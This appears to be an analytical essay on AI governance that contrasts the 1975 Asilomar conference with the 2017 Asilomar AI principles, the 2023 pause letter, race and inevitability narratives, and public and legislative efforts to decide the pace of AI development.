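The Future of Life Institute's own account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), supports them here. It gives the purpose as finding "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". Staff drafted a list of principles from existing reports, surveyed the invitees, revised the list, had small groups rework it at the meeting, and kept the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. This was a careful way to measure agreement among the guests, and people outside could read and sign the result.

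Blue and Hogan overstate the absence of AI's critics. They list Meredith Whittaker among those "conspicuously absent" from the conference, but the institute names her in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose book they cite on AI's environmental damage, spoke on the law panel, and officials from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union were on the policy panel. The other five critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, are not on the attendee list. So the meeting included some critics, but the organizers chose the guests, and nobody attended on behalf of the people whom AI systems had already harmed.

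The third charge, that the process entrenched industry control, rests on the biggest difference between the two meetings, which is who led them. Publicly funded researchers led the 1975 meeting. Blue and Hogan say that all the coordinators of the 2017 meeting had financial interests in AI. "All" is too strong, since four of the seven members of the scientific organizing committee were listed only with universities, but the other three had posts at Microsoft, Google and IBM. The guests included the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI and a founder of Google, and Musk was a sponsor.

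Berg thought this difference was decisive. In 2008 he advised scientists from public institutions to work with the wider public on regulation as early as possible, and warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Veterans of the 1975 meeting who returned to Asilomar in 2000 had similarly agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts. The biologists of 1975 were not wholly disinterested. Stanley Cohen, who took part, later shared the first biotechnology patent for work published in 1973. But their field had hardly any companies yet, whereas by 2017 companies employed many of the leading AI researchers.

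### What the pause letter asked

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's letter, is closer to Hurlbut's position than Blue and Hogan acknowledge when they treat it as another example of the same pattern. It contains four questions that begin "Should we", including whether to automate all jobs and whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, followed by the sentence "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Blue and Hogan quote the question about nonhuman minds as an example of hype but omit the sentence about who should decide.

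A footnote lists human germline modification, cloning, eugenics and research that makes pathogens more dangerous as things on which society has already "hit pause". The comparison shows what a stronger demand than a six-month break for experts would have looked like, because the American ban on germline trials comes from Congress.

After the questions, the letter turns to procedure. AI labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly, and developers should work with policymakers on new regulators, liability rules and the tracking of computing power. The public would get "a chance to adapt", a phrase Blue and Hogan rightly identify as passive. The institute asked whether to go ahead and said who should not decide, but offered citizens no way to answer.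 In Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it cited the 1975 conference as its precedent and said that stepping back can build trust and "subsequently accelerate progress". Hurlbut asks what would count as progress, but here the institute took the answer for granted.

The Future of Life Institute later moved further toward Hurlbut's position. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". This makes refusal the default and gives the public something like a veto. But people usually "buy in" to a plan someone else has made, and Ross found the same problem with consensus at the genome editing summits.

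The two moratoria also had different results. In 1974 biologists asked their colleagues to stop work that they themselves wanted to do, and the colleagues stopped. When a non-profit asked fiercely competing companies to stop in 2023, the leading ones carried on. After the six months ran out, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to more than 30,000 signatures, hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. The letter was only one of many pressures behind the hearings and the stronger draft.

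### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, described three competing memories of the 1975 meeting in his welcome address. Some people remember it as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elitist gathering that shut people out. They disagree partly because they are judging different aspects of the meeting.

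Berg judged the 1975 meeting by whether it let research go ahead safely. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, he said it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". He credited this to the narrow agenda, which kept participants focused on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Hurlbut and his co-authors object to that narrow agenda and to the assumption that geneticists are entitled to push research to its limits. Berg has a good case on his own terms. A few days of argument produced rules specific enough for a government agency to adopt, and it is hard to believe that a meeting on the future of farming, patents and human nature would have done so. The safety record is weaker evidence, because if the hazards were small to begin with, accidents would have been unlikely even without the rules.

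Scientists also considered it a success that Congress passed no law restricting their work. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut do not see this as evidence of public trust. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, made a stronger criticism at a scientific meeting in 2025. She said the Asilomar approach had made it harder for scientists to understand public concerns and had damaged trust in science around the world, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*.

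People who want stricter rules for AI can use the same history differently. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a country need not give up safeguards to win an AI race and that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. Recombinant DNA is a fair example. Researchers paused and accepted containment rules, along with local inspections in Cambridge, and an industry still grew. This counters the claim that safeguards must kill a field, but it does not answer Hurlbut, because it defends the rules by how little they hindered the field.

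The 2025 meeting tried to include people who had been left out in 1975. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes 300 participants from 25 countries, among them artists, social scientists and Indigenous organizations, discussing five broad themes that included AI in biology. They issued 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 percent of those present. In 1975 the scientists had committed themselves to specific limits, which the NIH could make conditions of its grants. The signatories of an entreaty ask others to act and promise nothing that a regulator could enforce.

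## Claims that AI progress is inevitable and that nations must race

Hurlbut came closest to writing about AI in a 2016 chapter with Margarita Boenig-Liptsin, "Technologies of Transcendence and the Singularity University". It appeared in a volume on transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits. The singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence would overtake human intelligence, an idea that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which people inside and outside it say is neither a university nor about the singularity.

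Hurlbut does not appear to have published on AI since. His 2020 chapter in a book about automated science was about biotechnology, and his January 2021 talk "Inevitable Progress" was about genome editing. In May 2025 the observatory he co-directs called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, a title broad enough to include AI. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* (2025) lists four principles for the charter, including "expand the range of questions for deliberation", but none mentions AI. Applying his argument to AI therefore means relying on other scholars or extending his reasoning to cases he has not discussed.

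Even Hurlbut's allies find it hard to avoid the lag narrative he objects to. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) quotes Jasanoff as saying the tools of biotechnology "are advancing faster than the conversations we need to have". She wanted a wider conversation, but she described the problem much as the scientists Hurlbut criticizes do.

### How AI comes to look inevitable

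The AI race narrative is the claim that a country or company must develop AI quickly because a rival will otherwise do so first. People often combine it with the claim that AI progress is inevitable, though the two fit together badly, since nobody needs to hurry toward something that will arrive anyway. They usually reconcile the two by saying that advanced AI is certain but who will own it is not. Google stressed that uncertainty in a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted by Abiri, which described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". But if a government can use policy to help its companies win, it can also use policy to slow them down.

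In 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, although their cultural, political and economic visions differed. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect, in which investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, summarize that study and then compare one text from each of three camps in the debate over AI's risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto for faster technological growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalized communities to shape research and to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison covers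 the texts' visions of the future, social values, views of science and how much power they give people to change course. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each describes a fixed future that only its own remedy can alter.

Calling all three positions claims of inevitability stretches the word. Hurlbut criticizes the claim that something will happen whatever we do, whereas a warning that it will happen unless we act is a reason to act. MIRI wants an international "off switch" and DAIR defends the right not to build, so both treat refusal as possible. The charge fits Andreessen better, since he dismisses nearly every alternative to market-driven innovation. Three texts are also too few to represent three movements.

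Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in law. They say the EU's AI Act assumes officials can identify risks in advance by sorting systems into categories. But the Act also bans some uses of AI outright, which would be odd if lawmakers believed AI's course was fixed. Their better example is President Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which treats AI as a strategic race and regulation as a possible hindrance to winning.

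In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) instead studied company leaders by closely reading two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett finds that both men say they are not prophets but prophesy anyway, presenting artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, as the next stage of history. They admit to risks but do not change their forecasts to account for them. They also make their companies seem necessary to the future while saying almost nothing about commercial interests.

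The evidence for treating AI progress as inevitable is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of investment and disputed technical choices as "deep learning worked". Amodei comes closest when he says that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett gives this hedge too little weight.

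Barkett argues that competitors have reasons to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from the position they share. But the two companies also court similar investors and officials, and he accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who hold that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false. Hurlbut similarly complains that claims of inevitability help bring about what they predict. Such an effect is plausible for AI, but neither study tests it. Barkett does not measure how readers responded, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

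### Does racing deliver what its supporters promise?

Abiri, a law professor, asks whether deregulation would make a country safer, as its supporters say, and leaves aside whether "arms race" is the right metaphor. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who hold it believe that even a small gain in speed protects a country better than oversight could by making AI less risky. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress did not enact it.

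The claim that nations must race to develop AI depends on three premises, and Abiri rejects them all. The first is that a lead lasts. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules substantially slow innovation. The third is that moving faster adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away. He argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and finally pushes rivals to deploy systems they cannot control.

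Abiri's first reply is his weakest. A gap on benchmarks is not the same as a gap in military or economic power, and a supporter of racing could say that a short lead is a reason to speed up. If AI accelerates AI research, a few months might matter a great deal. His argument that a temporary lead isn't worth a lasting loss of safeguards is stronger. Still, his case depends on whether racing makes a country safer. If it did, his objection would fail, but Hurlbut could still ask who had decided to race.

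### The human clone that never arrived

Confident predictions of this kind have failed before. In 2024 Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, reread what the technology magazine WIRED had published on human cloning. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. WIRED still regularly presented human cloning as unstoppable between 1997 and 2002. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don’t do it, someone else will." In a February 2001 cover story, a biotech executive said that somebody was already doing it because it was "too bloody easy". The story predicted a human clone within twelve months, but nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a person.

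Karpf thinks the word "inevitable" moved the argument from "if" to "when", so people who used it didn't have to explain why anyone should want human clones. He says the same of Altman's repeated promises that AGI is nearly certain and that someone else will build it if OpenAI does not. He argues that Altman should have to explain why that future is desirable.

The cloning precedent shows that an inevitability claim can be wrong, but it is less clear why this one was. Cloning was difficult (Dolly took 277 attempts), governments withheld money, and few people wanted the product. Karpf also dismisses the magazine's picture of scientists secretly defying the rules, because a real team would have to deceive its ethics board and falsify documents. He Jiankui did almost exactly that in 2018. His experiment led to three births but no industry, so Karpf may still be right that a technology needs much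 more than one determined rule-breaker.

Karpf's account of research funding fits AI badly. He argues that governments have strong control over the direction of science because private investors avoid basic research, whose results are too uncertain. But companies now pay for most work on the largest AI models, so a president who withdrew federal research grants, as Clinton did for cloning, would not stop them.

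### Who decided to continue, and who decided to wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its unreleased models had found on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Days later, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause such work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

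Her factual premise is strong. Mathematical knowledge spreads easily, and someone who secretly finds a weakness can exploit it while everyone else still trusts the system. She also argues that the research is worth wanting because testing cryptography strengthens it, which is much better than simply claiming that the research is inevitable. But her argument doesn't settle who should choose which weaknesses to look for, who should hear of them first, or how long banks and hospitals should get to prepare.

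In practice, an intelligence agency made a request and two companies responded. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The agency answers to elected officials, so it has a better claim to speak for the public than the companies do, but the public learned of its request from a newspaper.

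Amodei made the opposite choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published on 30 November. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Smaller-scale research would continue. Barkett had written that futures in which AGI develops at a different pace "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays. Amodei, one of the executives who wrote those essays, proposed such a future two years later.

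The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about seven percent of its length. The figure comes from a model and measures only postponement, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. It is still a reason not to expect much from one company's restraint. But we can't infer from it what a delay by all the leading companies would achieve, or whether Anthropic should be the one to choose.

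Amodei chose six weeks, and he could have chosen two or none. Neither people who think six weeks is too short nor patients who might want the next model sooner can change that. A slower pace may well be wise, but the decision was only about speed, as in the lag narrative.

### If the rivalry is real

None of this helps a government that expects its rival to carry on. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. Their results are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's listed first.

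| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If nation B holds back, nation A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. A therefore races either way, B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither is greedy or deceived by a story about inevitability, so telling A that it is free to stop does not solve this collective-action problem.

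This conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose racing alone is dangerous enough that each player prefers joint restraint, valuing it at 4 and racing alone at only 3. A should now hold back if it expects B to do the same. If we treat the numbers as amounts of value and write *p* for the chance that B holds back, A gets 3*p* + 1 on average by waiting and *p* + 2 by racing, so waiting is better when *p* is above one half. Each side now needs to trust the other, and inspections that show each what the other is doing could be enough to build that trust. Anyone who keeps saying that the rival will never stop lowers *p* and so makes racing look more sensible.

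According to the essay on historical precedents in Issues in Science and Technology, innovations "are made by people, and so they can be governed by people". The table shows a gap in that reasoning, because the people who make an innovation may not be the people who want to govern it. American voters cannot pass laws for Chinese laboratories, but they can for American ones, and a law that binds every company in a country changes the payoffs for all of them at once. Rivalry among domestic companies is therefore a reason to use public authority. Doing the same between countries requires a treaty with some way to check compliance, which is far harder to get.

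AI progress has also been measured. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for its new model in November 2026. Critics who treat rapid progress as a sales pitch have to explain that rise. But companies were racing at the time, so the rise can't show how fast AI would advance if they were not.

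AI is also far more valuable than human cloning. A country that bans human cloning gives up very little, but one that refused advanced AI could lose industries to countries that adopted it and fall behind them militarily. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that a single country could stay out of AI without major losses.

If Hurlbut granted that the rivalry is real, progress is fast and AI is valuable, he would have to give up any hope that one country's refusal could settle the matter, and he could no longer treat predictions of powerful AI as mere rhetoric. But his claim about authority would still hold. In a real arms race, legislatures still vote on military budgets, and nobody thinks the existence of an enemy entitles weapons manufacturers to set them. A public that understood the table might choose to race, and Hurlbut would have to accept that result, but the public would have made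 the choice itself and could attach conditions or change its mind.

### Where the public has had a say

American voters have already made some binding decisions about AI's infrastructure. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

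Through these votes, the public exercised real power without needing a company's cooperation, but the votes were mainly about local harms. A resident could vote against a data centre because of its water use and still want AI to advance as fast as possible elsewhere. The measures also can't stop a developer from moving to another town. If enough towns refuse, construction may become slower and more expensive, which would affect the pace of AI even though nobody voted on that.

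Congress could address AI more directly through three proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

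Hurlbut would probably find the bills incomplete, because a regulator that can reject only dangerous models has no reason to consider whether a safe one is worth having. Still, if a public body had the power to limit the growth of capabilities, it would make the kind of decision Amodei made in November, instead of a company.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, a month after the companies are due to have their auditors. The accord covers how companies should manage AI development but lets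 them decide whether to pursue it.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general. Officials now have to use this term even for an ordinary chatbot, although it refers to the future AI that the chatbot's makers predict.
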